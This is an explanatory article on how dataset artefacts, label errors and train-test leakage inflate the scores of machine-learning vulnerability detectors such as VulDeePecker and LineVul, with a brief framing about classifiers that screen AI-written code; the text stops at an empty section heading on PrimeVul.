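# Dataset artefacts in learned vulnerability detectors, and whether the same failure affects classifiers that screen AI-written code

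## What a learned vulnerability detector is and how it is trained

A learned vulnerability detector is a machine-learning model that predicts whether source code contains a security flaw. Researchers train these models on code labelled vulnerable or safe, and many of the models score well by exploiting accidental patterns in the training data, such as the length of the flawed functions or the words in them. Software teams now also use classifiers and reviewing models to screen code written by AI agents before merging or deploying it, and these screens might fail in the same way.

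### A vulnerability and its fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. The CVE Program's *Terminology* adds that the flaw must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The textbook example in the C language is a copy into a buffer, a block of memory of fixed size, that is too small for what arrives:

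```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[24];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The first line of the body reserves 24 bytes for `buf`. The function `strcpy` then copies `name` into `buf`, up to and including the zero byte that ends every C string, without checking whether it fits. Since the zero byte takes up one of the 24 bytes, a name longer than 23 characters overwrites neighbouring memory. According to MITRE's *CWE-120*, the catalogue entry for this kind of error, such overflows generally crash the program, and attackers can often use them to run their own code.

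The repair replaces the copy with one that has a limit:

```c
    strncpy(buf, name, sizeof(buf) - 1);
    buf[sizeof(buf) - 1] = '\0';
```

The second line writes the closing zero byte, because `strncpy` can leave it out when the text fills the available space. MITRE rates this kind of replacement as only moderately effective, since a programmer can still get the limit wrong by one. The rest of the function is unchanged, so a working detector has to respond to a difference this small.

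Researchers refer to such flaws using two catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, and the overflow above is CWE-120. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each particular flaw in a particular product. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) is a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database traces it to two weakness types, improper input validation (CWE-20) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of CVEs published in 2024 at over 40,000.

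### The function-level task

Most of the research studies detectors that receive the text of a single function and return 1 for vulnerable or 0 for safe. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) collected the 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection that leading software engineering and security venues published between 2020 and 2024. It found that 88% of them framed the task this way, including 95% of those from 2024. Some of the papers also worked on single lines or statements, but only 10 of the 81 used a whole file, commit, program or repository.

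Reviews with a different scope give a similar picture. Of the 227 language-model studies that Kaniewski and colleagues examined, 156 asked whether code was vulnerable, 90 asked which type of vulnerability it contained, and 27 asked whether it contained one named type (some did more than one). *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), which maps research on training with few labels, counted 28 studies that evaluated only on functions, while no other choice of unit appeared in more than three. Function-level training and evaluation have persisted through several generations of models, and *Mitigating fix reversal* (November 2026) still describes them as typical.

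Working with single functions is practical because they are easy to extract from a project, most fit into a model's input, and each yields one label and one prediction to score. However, a function's text leaves out the rest of the program. If all the code that calls `greet` rejects long names first, the overflow never happens. Whether anyone can judge a function without that information is a separate dispute.

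### Where the labels come from

Training requires many labelled functions, which researchers get mainly from synthetic test suites or from the repair history of real software.

The main public store of synthetic cases is the Software Assurance Reference Dataset of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Black (2025), in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, counts over 450,000 programs, most of them a page or two of code written or generated for testing. The best-known suite is Juliet, which the National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software first generated in 2011. A generator turns a basic instance of a weakness into up to 30 more complicated variants, for example by passing the data through several functions before the flaw takes effect. By version 1.2 the suite held 61,387 C and C++ programs. Flawed code comes with a corrected counterpart. According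 to the header of one case in *juliet test suite c 1 3*, a copy on the Hugging Face platform, the bad version starts with a small buffer and the good version with a large one, and a loop then copies the data to a string. These labels are about as certain as labels can be, because the generator inserted the flaw. The code is also very uniform, and Black advises the greatest care in training machine-learning systems on it.

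Real-world labels come mostly from fixing commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code that repaired a known vulnerability. Dataset builders find these commits by following the links in CVE records or by searching commit messages for security-related words. They then label the old version of each function the commit changed as vulnerable. The safe examples are the repaired versions and the functions the commit left unchanged, in proportions that vary by dataset. BigVul, one of the most used datasets, was built this way from 348 open-source C and C++ projects. A third, less common source of labels is static analysis tools, which search code for known error patterns without running it.

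The "safe" label means only that nobody has reported a flaw in the function so far, so *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) calls such functions "uncertain". The "vulnerable" label also has defects, and they affect much of the field because so many papers use the same few datasets. Of the 81 papers surveyed by Risse and colleagues, 53 used BigVul, Devign or ReVeal.

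Researchers set part of the dataset aside for testing. For each function in the remainder, the model produces a number between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to move that number towards the label. After training, a threshold, often 0.5, is used to convert the number into a verdict. The label applies to the whole function, so nothing in this procedure ties the number to the faulty line. The model can reduce its training error by using any feature of the text that tends to accompany the label, whether or not that feature is related to security.

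### Families of detector

The first deep-learning detectors processed code as a sequence of tokens, the words and symbols of the program. *SHERLOCK* (2025) names two founding examples. VulDeePecker covered two types of vulnerability. It processed extracts of code in both directions with a recurrent network, which carries information along the sequence. Russell and colleagues used a convolutional network, which picks up short local patterns, and released a labelled dataset of 1.2 million C and C++ functions.

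Graph networks take a graph of the function as input instead of its text. The nodes are pieces of code, and the edges are relations between them, such as which statements can run after which and which statements pass a value to which others. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a detector called ReVeal, which shares its name with a dataset and merges several such graphs into one before classifying the function.

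Detectors built on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, start from a model that has already been trained. CodeBERT, for example, has 125 million parameters and was trained on a large body of code. Researchers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. The detector LineVul was made this way. *A systematic literature Review for Transformer-based Software Vulnerability detection* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 transformer studies from 2021 to 2025.

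A prompted language model needs no further training. The researcher gives the model a function and asks whether it is vulnerable, perhaps with a few solved examples or a request to reason step by step. The researcher uses the labelled dataset only for testing and for any examples in the prompt, so a prompted model has less opportunity to learn the dataset's regularities than a fine-tuned one.

The newest family consists of agents, language models that can take actions such as opening files and running programs. *Revelio* (2026) distinguishes them from single-function classifiers because they inspect code, call tools and take the whole repository into account. Some also construct an input that triggers the suspected flaw and run the program on it, which yields reproducible evidence. In *DREA* (2026), the agent starts from a hypothesis about a target function and gathers evidence for or against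 it across the project. The accompanying test set has 100 Python vulnerabilities, each with its fix and complete repository. The benchmark *VulnGym* (August 2026) found that the coding agents it tested had limited ability to detect vulnerabilities in whole repositories and to trace how they arise.

### How to read a detector's score

Each of a detector's verdicts on labelled functions falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe function that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it does not flag. The usual performance measures are ratios calculated from the number of functions in each group.

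| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of safe functions that the detector flags |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector when vulnerable functions are rare. Risse and colleagues point out that only 4.5% of the functions in BigVul are labelled vulnerable, so a program that labels every function safe is 95.5% accurate on that dataset.

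Unlike the measures in the table, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on where the threshold is set. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen vulnerable function a higher number than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5, the baseline that *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) uses. Descriptions of AUCs in this literature need checking against that scale. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) describes an AUC of 0.63 as strong, on a test where safe functions outnumbered vulnerable ones and the best F1 of any model was 0.46.

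When vulnerable functions are rare, the measure that suffers most is precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. In a project of 10,000 functions, of which 100 (1%) are vulnerable, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 80 of the vulnerable functions and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 80 of its 575 alarms would be correct, a precision of 14%, and reviewers would work through about six false alarms for each real flaw. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, the same detector would have a precision of 94%. To reach 50% precision in the 10,000-function project at the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

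These figures are realistic, though the false positive rate is favourable to the detector. Chakraborty and colleagues counted known vulnerable functions in whole projects and found 1,477 among the 91,392 functions of Linux (1.6%) and 82 among the 7,739 of the system emulator QEMU (1.1%). The share was far higher in the small network tool tcpdump, at 140 of 612 (23%). For models trained on languages other than C and C++, *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) measured false positive rates between 6% and 69%. When Chakraborty and colleagues moved four published detectors from their original datasets to entire codebases, precision fell by up to 95 percentage points. The rarity of vulnerable functions explains only part of that drop, since they also found models basing predictions on specific tokens.

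F1 has a trap of its own, because a detector can earn a respectable F1 without examining any code. Suppose that a share p of n functions is vulnerable and that a program flags every one of them. Then TP = pn, FP = (1 − p)n and FN = 0. Precision is p, recall is 1, and

F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p).

This is the always-flag baseline. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that no classifier that gives every example the same score can have a higher expected F1. If such a classifier flags c of the n functions, its expected F1 is 2cp / (pn + c). This rises with c, so it is highest at c = n, where it reduces to the formula above. A model that has learned nothing therefore increases its expected F1 by flagging more functions, but its false positive rate also rises, reaching 100% when it flags them all.

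The baseline is 66.7% when half the functions are vulnerable. The table below shows the baselines for three widely used datasets, calculated from the vulnerable shares that Risse and colleagues give and assuming that the test portion has the same share as the whole dataset. The last column shows the best F1 that they took from the literature.

| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | Always-flag F1 | Best F1 in the literature |
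|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 47.9% | 64.8% | 67.86% |
| BigVul | 4.5% | 8.6% | 96.46% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 10.2% | 48.28% |

The best detector on Devign beats the baseline by about three points, but the gap on BigVul is much larger, and indiscriminate flagging cannot explain it. Yet Risse and colleagues got results comparable to the state of the art from a simple classifier that used only how often each word occurred in a function, without word order or code structure.

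## What counts as an artefact, a shortcut or a spurious correlation

A classifier that just counts words can do well on BigVul only if word counts help predict the labels. This is not a fault in itself, because a word like `strcpy` has a real connection with security flaws, but other words may just be common in the projects that supplied the vulnerable examples. To distinguish these cases, we need separate names for a pattern in the dataset, the statistics it produces and the rule a model learns from them.

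### From dataset to decision rule

An artefact is a pattern that correlates with a dataset's labels because of how the dataset was built. Suppose a researcher takes most of the vulnerable functions from a project that uses tabs for indentation, and most of the safe ones from a project that uses spaces. Tabs will then correlate with the label "vulnerable", even if every label is correct.

The artefact appears in the data as a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not come from the vulnerability and may not hold in other code. If a detector trained on this dataset learns to flag functions with tabs, that rule is a shortcut.

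Finding an artefact in a dataset does not show that a detector trained on it relies on that artefact. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for spurious correlations in text classifiers, points out that a model may rely on only some of those in its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise separate "shortcut opportunities" in the data from the rule a network learns.

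An ordinary test set cannot show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing when position no longer indicated the class. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the classes in the training pictures, and nothing there marked shape as the intended feature. Test pictures from the same source had the same arrangement, so a rule based on position scored as well as one based on shape. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to harder conditions.

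### The causal picture

Call the collection process C, the surface feature S (here, tabs) and the label Y. C influences both S and Y, because the choice of projects determines how the code looks and how often it is vulnerable. S and Y do not influence each other. Within any one project c, then, S carries no information about Y, but across the whole dataset

P(Y = 1 | S) = Σ P(Y = 1 | C = c) · P(C = c | S), summed over all c.

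A function's formatting indicates where it probably came from, and its origin predicts its likely label. Suppose that half the functions come from project A, where 50% are vulnerable and 80% use tabs, and half from project B, where 10% are vulnerable and 20% use tabs. Of the functions with tabs, (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 42% are vulnerable. For functions with spaces, the figure is 18%. A detector that looks only at indentation therefore beats chance on this dataset, but it can't distinguish vulnerable functions from the rest within project B, where 10% are vulnerable whatever their indentation.

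Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, built a case of this kind with Android apps. They trained a malware classifier on harmless apps from the Google Play store and malicious apps from Chinese app markets. It found 96.4% of the malware, compared with 84.6% when they retrained it with malicious apps that also came from Google Play. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" in the first classifier was the address play.google.com, so it had partly learned to recognise the store.

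The usual way to check for a causal link is to intervene. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a correlation is causal if changing one variable also changes the other, and machine-learning researchers mostly have to guess at this from data they did not control. Intervening is easier with code, because anyone can replace the tabs with spaces and see that the flaw is still there. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) adds that a model can learn to separate causal features from spurious ones only if some training examples break the correlation, and certain causal training methods try to supply such examples.

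The literature has no agreed definition. *UNMASK* uses a purely statistical one, in which an attribute value a and a label y form an artefact if P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). Taken literally, this includes a missing length check, which predicts the label because it is the flaw. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. This is too broad for vulnerabilities, which have many causes, none of them necessary. For example, `strcpy` can make one function vulnerable even though other functions are vulnerable without it. *VISION* (2025), which is about vulnerability detection, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) both require the association to come from coincidence or from an outside variable that affects both the feature and the label, which fits the causal picture above.

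*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that already exist in the world from those that a dataset introduces. Waterbirds tend to appear in front of water, whereas a signature that happens to be on the pictures of one kind of bird is correlated with that bird only because of how the dataset was collected. Both correlations can lead to shortcuts, but only the signature is an artefact in the sense used here.

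### Buffer sizes in the VulDeePecker dataset

The best-known example in vulnerability detection concerns VulDeePecker, an early detector that used a recurrent network to process extracts of code. Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) built its dataset from real projects and synthetic test programs. Each example is a snippet consisting of a call to a library function, such as `strcpy`, and the lines connected with its arguments. The buffer-error part of the dataset has 39,757 snippets, of which 10,444 (26%) are labelled vulnerable.

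Arp and colleagues checked a random selection of snippets by hand and noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted the sizes of the character arrays in the dataset by class. The table gives their counts for five sizes. Its last column is a likelihood ratio calculated from those counts, which measures how much more often a buffer size occurs in safe snippets than in vulnerable ones, adjusted for the number of snippets in each class.

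| Array size | Arrays in total | Arrays in safe snippets | Likelihood ratio for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 53 (75.7%) | 1.1 |
| 32 | 116 | 115 (99.1%) | 41 |
| 100 | 6,364 | 4,315 (67.8%) | 0.75 |
| 128 | 26 | 24 (92.3%) | 4.3 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96 (96.0%) | 8.6 |

For size 32 the calculation is (115 / 29,313) ÷ (1 / 10,444) ≈ 41, where 29,313 is the number of safe snippets. Before looking at any code, the odds that a snippet is safe are 29,313 to 10,444, or 2.8 to 1. An array of size 32 multiplies those odds by 41, to 115 to 1. No rule of C makes 32 bytes safer than 48. Whether a buffer overflows depends on its size compared with the amount of data written to it, so the number 32 on its own is a clear example of an artefact.

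The figure of 41 is rough, though, because it combines counts of arrays with class sizes measured in snippets, and a snippet may contain several arrays. It also depends on a single array in the vulnerable class; with two, it would be 20. For size 128, chance is a serious possibility. If 74% of arrays are in safe snippets and each is an independent draw, 24 or more out of 26 would be in safe snippets about 2% of the time, and a dataset with many different array sizes will produce a few such results.

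These sizes are also too rare to explain a high score. There are only 242 arrays of size 32, 128 or 1,024, so they appear in at most 0.6% of the dataset's snippets. Size 100 makes up 95% of the arrays in the table, but it barely separates the classes, since 68% of those arrays are in safe snippets and 74% of all snippets are safe.

### Did the network learn a shortcut?

Arp and colleagues rebuilt VulDeePecker and used layer-wise relevance propagation to find which tokens it relied on. This method traces a network's output back through its layers and assigns each input token a share of it. They took the ten most relevant tokens in each training snippet and counted how often each token appeared among them. A token called INT1 was in the top ten for 70.8% of snippets, an opening parenthesis for 61.1%, an asterisk for 47.2%, INT2 for 45.7% and INT0 for 38.8%. The INT tokens stand for numbers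 in the code and, according to Arp and colleagues, often correspond to buffer sizes. They concluded that VulDeePecker relied on combinations of artefacts.

They supported this by comparing models, setting each model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 2.9%, the rate Li and colleagues had reported for buffer errors. A linear support vector machine, which adds up weights for short runs of tokens and ignores where in the snippet they occur, did best with runs of three.

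| Model | Parameters | AUC | True positive rate at 2.9% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker (rebuilt) | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| Linear model, runs of three tokens | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |
| Automatically chosen ensemble | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |

At the same false-alarm rate, the linear model missed 3.7% of the vulnerable snippets, while the network, which is 18 times as large, missed 18.2%. Their AUCs are almost the same and do not show this difference.

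The argument that buffer sizes influence the network has a gap, because the rebuilt system replaces every number, including 32, with a generic token before the network receives the snippet. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) had made this point themselves a year earlier in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They called it "misleading" to interpret the tokens INT0 and INT1 as particular buffer sizes, since the network does not receive the numbers they replaced.

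In their example, from the same dataset, a program reserves space for 50 wide characters and then copies 100 into it. Token numbering restarts on each line, so 50 and 100 both become INT0. If a programmer fixed the program by reserving space for 100, the tokens would not change, and the network would have to classify the flawed and fixed versions the same way.

The rebuilt network therefore cannot have learned the link between size 32 and safety directly as a shortcut, though it might still respond to other tokens that tend to accompany such arrays. The original network could have learned the link, because Li and colleagues describe replacing only the names of variables and functions, which would leave the numbers in place.

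Warnecke and colleagues tested relevance scores by blanking out the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how quickly the network's confidence in its original prediction fell. On VulDeePecker, relevance propagation came third of six methods, close behind the best two, so the tokens it ranks highest do affect the output. But the six methods produced noticeably different top tens for the same detector. Counting top-ten appearances also favours tokens that occur in nearly every snippet, such as parentheses.

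A token with a high score can still be relevant to security. In the example from Warnecke and colleagues, INT1 appears where a line contains two different numbers, as in `100-1`. The repair of `greet` also subtracts one, to leave room for the closing zero byte. A network that responds to this pattern might be using evidence about security or a habit of whoever wrote the test programs. The score would be the same in both cases.

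The linear model finds 96% of the vulnerable snippets using runs of three tokens, so a model can score well on this dataset without comparing the size of a buffer with the length of the data. This result is weaker evidence about the network, which might have learned something else, particularly as it did worse than the linear model. Arp and colleagues say only that the network likely just combines special tokens.

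The paper reports no experiment that changes the suspected cue for VulDeePecker and measures the effect. It does report one for a different task, identifying who wrote a program. Contestants in a programming competition tend to paste the same personal template into every solution, including parts they never use. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two published methods fell by 48%. After retraining without that code, it was only 6% and 7% below the original. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a list of relevant tokens. It is fair to conclude that VulDeePecker's dataset contains artefacts and is easy to solve without understanding overflows. The network's reliance on any particular artefact is plausible but unproven.

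### Faults that are easy to confuse with shortcuts

The dataset can have artefacts even when its labels are right. Li and colleagues checked 1,000 random snippets from the synthetic part and found six with wrong labels, which they considered too few to matter. All six were mislabelled because a statement in the safe code was identical to one in vulnerable code. Random label errors make training harder without favouring any feature, but errors with a common cause can, in larger numbers, create a spurious correlation of their own. For example, if an analysis tool supplies the labels and wrongly reports every `strcpy`, a detector that learns to do the same will score perfectly against those labels.

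Leakage between training and test data also inflates scores. If a copy of a test function is in the training set, the model can memorise the answer. Arp and colleagues count this as one form of "data snooping", which they found at least partly present in 73% of the 30 security papers they examined. A better split removes leaked copies but leaves most artefacts in place. If a researcher deleted every duplicate from the tabs-and-spaces dataset, tabs would still predict the label in both the training and test sets.

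Sometimes the input lacks the information needed to determine the label. VulDeePecker cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, which can remove the line that sets the length of the data, and its INT tokens hide the sizes. Arp and colleagues classify this as a case of inaccurate labels. It seems better to call it missing information, since the label is still right for the original code. Missing information also encourages shortcuts, because without the deciding line the model can reduce its training error only by using whatever else happens to correlate with the label.

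Distribution shift is a difference between the code a model learned from and the code it is used on. A shift often exposes a shortcut, but without one a shortcut can keep working for years. A shift can also hurt a detector that has no shortcuts, for example when the code uses a library that did not exist during training. It is often impossible to tell from scores alone which explanation is right. In one test on buffer errors, Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 3.4% on snippets from the synthetic suite and 22.9% on snippets from real software. They suspected that the network had seen too few real examples, since there were about 18 times as many synthetic ones, but the same gap would appear if the network had learned rules that only suit synthetic code.

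### Evidence, useful prior or shortcut?

*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) divides the features of code into those that contribute to a vulnerability and those that falsely correlate with it. Indentation clearly belongs in the second group. Other cues are harder to classify, and their classification can depend on the detector's purpose. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation may be a valid signal in one setting and spurious in another.

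A detector that flags every call to `strcpy` is using real evidence. The call passes the test of intervention, since replacing it in `greet` with a copy that has a correct limit removes the overflow. But the rule is still bad, because using `strcpy` to copy a two-letter constant into 24 bytes is harmless. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar mistake in image recognition, where networks label a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. The texture is a real property of elephants, but the networks rely on it and ignore the shape.

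The `strcpy` rule may also be a shortcut, depending on why the detector is so confident in it. A detector might flag the call at 95% because 95% of such calls in its training data were vulnerable. The proportion could be that high if the dataset's builders searched for fixes that mention `strcpy`. The call would still be some evidence of a vulnerability, but most of the weight the detector gives it would be an artefact of how the data was collected. A good test would be to run the detector on two functions that both call `strcpy`, only one of which checks the length first.

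A detector that flags long functions relies on a feature that fails the test of intervention, since padding a function with a hundred harmless lines does not create a flaw. But length may well correlate with flaws in code outside any dataset, because more lines give more opportunities for a mistake. If each line independently had a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw in n lines would be 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^n, which is 0.4% for 20 lines and 3.9% for 200. Length would then be a useful prior, meaning information about how likely a flaw is before anyone examines the code. A team with time to review only some of its functions could sensibly start with the long ones.

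The same rule is a shortcut when it is used to judge a particular function. In this example 96% of the 200-line functions would be safe, and the rule cannot tell which ones make up the other 4%. It also ranks the two versions of `greet` from the start of the previous section in the wrong order, because the repair replaces one line with two and so makes the function look slightly more suspicious. Even when such a detector is right, it does not help locate the fault. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) measures how well detectors locate faults by checking whether the lines that contributed most to a detector's alarm are the vulnerable ones.

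The hardest case is a detector that recognises a badly maintained project, say from its naming habits or old-fashioned style. Here the common cause is poor maintenance rather than the collection process, because poor maintenance affects how the code looks and also leads to more flaws. In a close parallel from medicine, Geirhos and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans that learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, the network predicted reasonably well until it received scans from new hospitals.

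Recognising which project a function comes from can greatly change the estimated chance that the function is vulnerable. In the counts by Chakraborty and colleagues, 23% of the functions in tcpdump had a known vulnerability, against 1.6% in Linux, so recognising tcpdump raises the estimate fourteenfold without any analysis of the function. Some of that difference may be an artefact of reporting, if people have looked harder for flaws in some projects than in others. Even if all of it is real, the higher estimate applies equally to every function in tcpdump, including the 77% with no known vulnerability. A security team could use the estimate as a prior when deciding which project to audit, though it would be better to look up the project's record directly. A team that used it to decide whether a particular function is safe to deploy would be relying on a shortcut, and running an automatic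 formatter over the code could change the verdict without removing any flaws.

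## How vulnerability datasets acquire artefacts

A detector can learn to recognise a project only if the dataset links that project with a label. These links arise from ordinary decisions about where to get flawed code, how to label it, which functions to use as safe examples and how to split the data into training and test sets.

### Templates in synthetic suites

The generator behind Juliet turns each basic flaw into dozens of programs. Any accidental difference between the flawed and corrected versions of the basic program, such as in buffer size, reappears in all of them. Most of VulDeePecker's buffer-error snippets were synthetic, so its suspicious array sizes may have arisen this way.

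Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) found in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* that only 16% of Juliet's 253,002 functions are unique. They counted a function as a duplicate if another function with the same label matched it apart from names, values and a few statements.

A detector that scores well on the dataset it was trained on can do poorly on other code. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) trained the transformer detector LineVul on Juliet, where it reached an F1 of 94.5%. On three datasets of real code, Devign, BigVul and ICVul, its F1 was 54.0%, 10.7% and 51.2%. Flagging every function as vulnerable would score about 63%, 11% and 58%, so the detector did no better than that on any of the three.

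Synthetic training data only partly explains why detectors perform poorly on real-world code. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) ran the already trained VulDeePecker on real-world code and measured a precision of 11%. Retraining it on real code raised precision only to 18%.

### Labels from fixing commits

If every function changed by a fixing commit is labelled vulnerable, some labels will be wrong, because developers often tidy up, rename things or adjust neighbouring functions in the same commit. Croft and colleagues took 70 random functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets, and two of the researchers independently judged whether the changed lines were related to the reported flaw. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, did a stricter audit with 50 functions per dataset and three annotators. They took their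 figures for BigVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul from an earlier audit that used the same method.

| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Croft and colleagues | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 100% | not audited |
| Devign | 80% | 24% |
| BigVul | 54% | 25% |
| D2A | 29% | not audited |
| CVEfixes | not audited | 52% |
| DiverseVul | not audited | 60% |

The two audits differ most on Devign. Croft and colleagues accepted the vulnerable label for functions that only call vulnerable code and for unclear cases, while Ding and colleagues required the function to be a security risk by itself. This explains only part of the gap. Ding and colleagues found that 58% of their Devign sample had nothing to do with security, so the teams must also disagree about which commits fix vulnerabilities.

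In BigVul, 47% of the wrong labels that Croft and colleagues found came from identifying the wrong commit, 28% from supporting changes that accompanied a real fix, and 25% from unrelated edits. D2A's labels come from a static analysis tool, and over 97% of the warnings in the dataset belong to the tool's least reliable class. D2A's builders also searched commit messages for security-related words, which selected many commits that mention "memory" without fixing unsafe memory use.

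Errors like these can create artefacts because they are not random. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions, and Croft and colleagues found that most of the project's vulnerability reports had been traced incorrectly in the dataset. If Chromium makes up a smaller share of the safe functions, its coding style predicts the label "vulnerable" even where there is no flaw.

One experiment suggests that detectors learn the labelling errors. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on each dataset and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these were originally labelled "vulnerable", so every alarm counted as correct under the old labels. Under the corrected labels, precision fell from 100% to about 71% for Devign, 50% for BigVul and 20% for D2A. These figures are slightly below the share of correct labels in each sample, so LineVul flagged the mislabelled functions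 at least as readily as the truly vulnerable ones. The samples are small, but a detector that had learned to recognise flaws should have done much better.

### Safe examples and mixed projects

BigVul's safe examples are the functions that a fixing commit left unchanged in the files it edited. The vulnerable examples are the functions the commit changed, so the label also reflects whether a function was edited. If every line is equally likely to need an edit, a commit is ten times as likely to change a 200-line function as a 20-line one. Length would then predict the label even if the commit only tidied up the code.

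Adding the repaired version of each vulnerable function to the safe class helps, because the two versions have nearly the same length and style. But unrelated safe functions usually outnumber the repaired ones. Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul training set has 32 safe functions for each vulnerable one, so at most about 3% of its safe examples can be repairs.

A function can also enter a dataset twice, first labelled safe and then labelled vulnerable once a later commit fixes a flaw in it. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 15% of the vulnerable functions in the ReVeal dataset also appear there as safe.

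Mixing projects adds another cue, since known flaws are far more common in some projects than in others. Datasets also differ in the kinds of flaw they contain. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory errors dominate BigVul and PrimeVul, while CleanVul and SafeCoder consist largely of web flaws such as SQL injection. Testing on a second dataset does not always avoid these problems, because datasets overlap. For example, about 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities are also in DiverseVul.

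### Copies and random splits

Dataset builders collect code from many versions of the same project, so the same function often appears more than once, and copies can end up in both the training and test sets. Croft and colleagues measured the effect of this leakage by training LineVul and then removing test functions that had a near copy in the training data. They scored LineVul with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

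| Dataset | Functions with a near copy | MCC with copies | MCC without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |

Memorisation explains most of the score on D2A, where each unique function has 57 duplicates on average. It explains almost nothing on BigVul, so the high scores there must have another cause.

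Ding and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting only vulnerable test functions that matched a training function exactly, ignoring spaces and line breaks. In CVEfixes, 18.9% of vulnerable test functions had leaked from the training data, compared with 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul's builders had already removed exact duplicates but missed copies with different spacing.

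Li, Bui and colleagues discarded 94% of BigVul's function pairs because the versions before and after the commit were identical. Almost exactly the same share of BigVul's functions is labelled safe, so the discarded pairs are mostly the unchanged functions that make up the safe class. They are useless as examples of a repair, but their presence is not evidence that 94% of the dataset leaked.

Most researchers split their data at random, which causes leakage even when the dataset contains no copies. Ding and colleagues found a QEMU commit that fixed the same flaw in several functions in the same way, and a random split had scattered those functions across the training and test sets. A random split can also put a repaired function in the training set and its older, vulnerable version in the test set, which lets the detector learn from a future repair, as it never could in real use.

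A chronological split prevents this by training on older commits and testing on newer ones. It also introduces a distribution shift, because code changes over time, but the effect on performance may be small. Croft and colleagues sorted three datasets by date, trained LineVul on the oldest 40% and tested it on five successive later periods. They found no significant decline in performance as the test data got newer, although five periods are few for detecting a trend. All five periods came after the training data, so the experiment does not measure how much a random split would have inflated the scores.

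### PrimeVul: cleaner labels and lower scores

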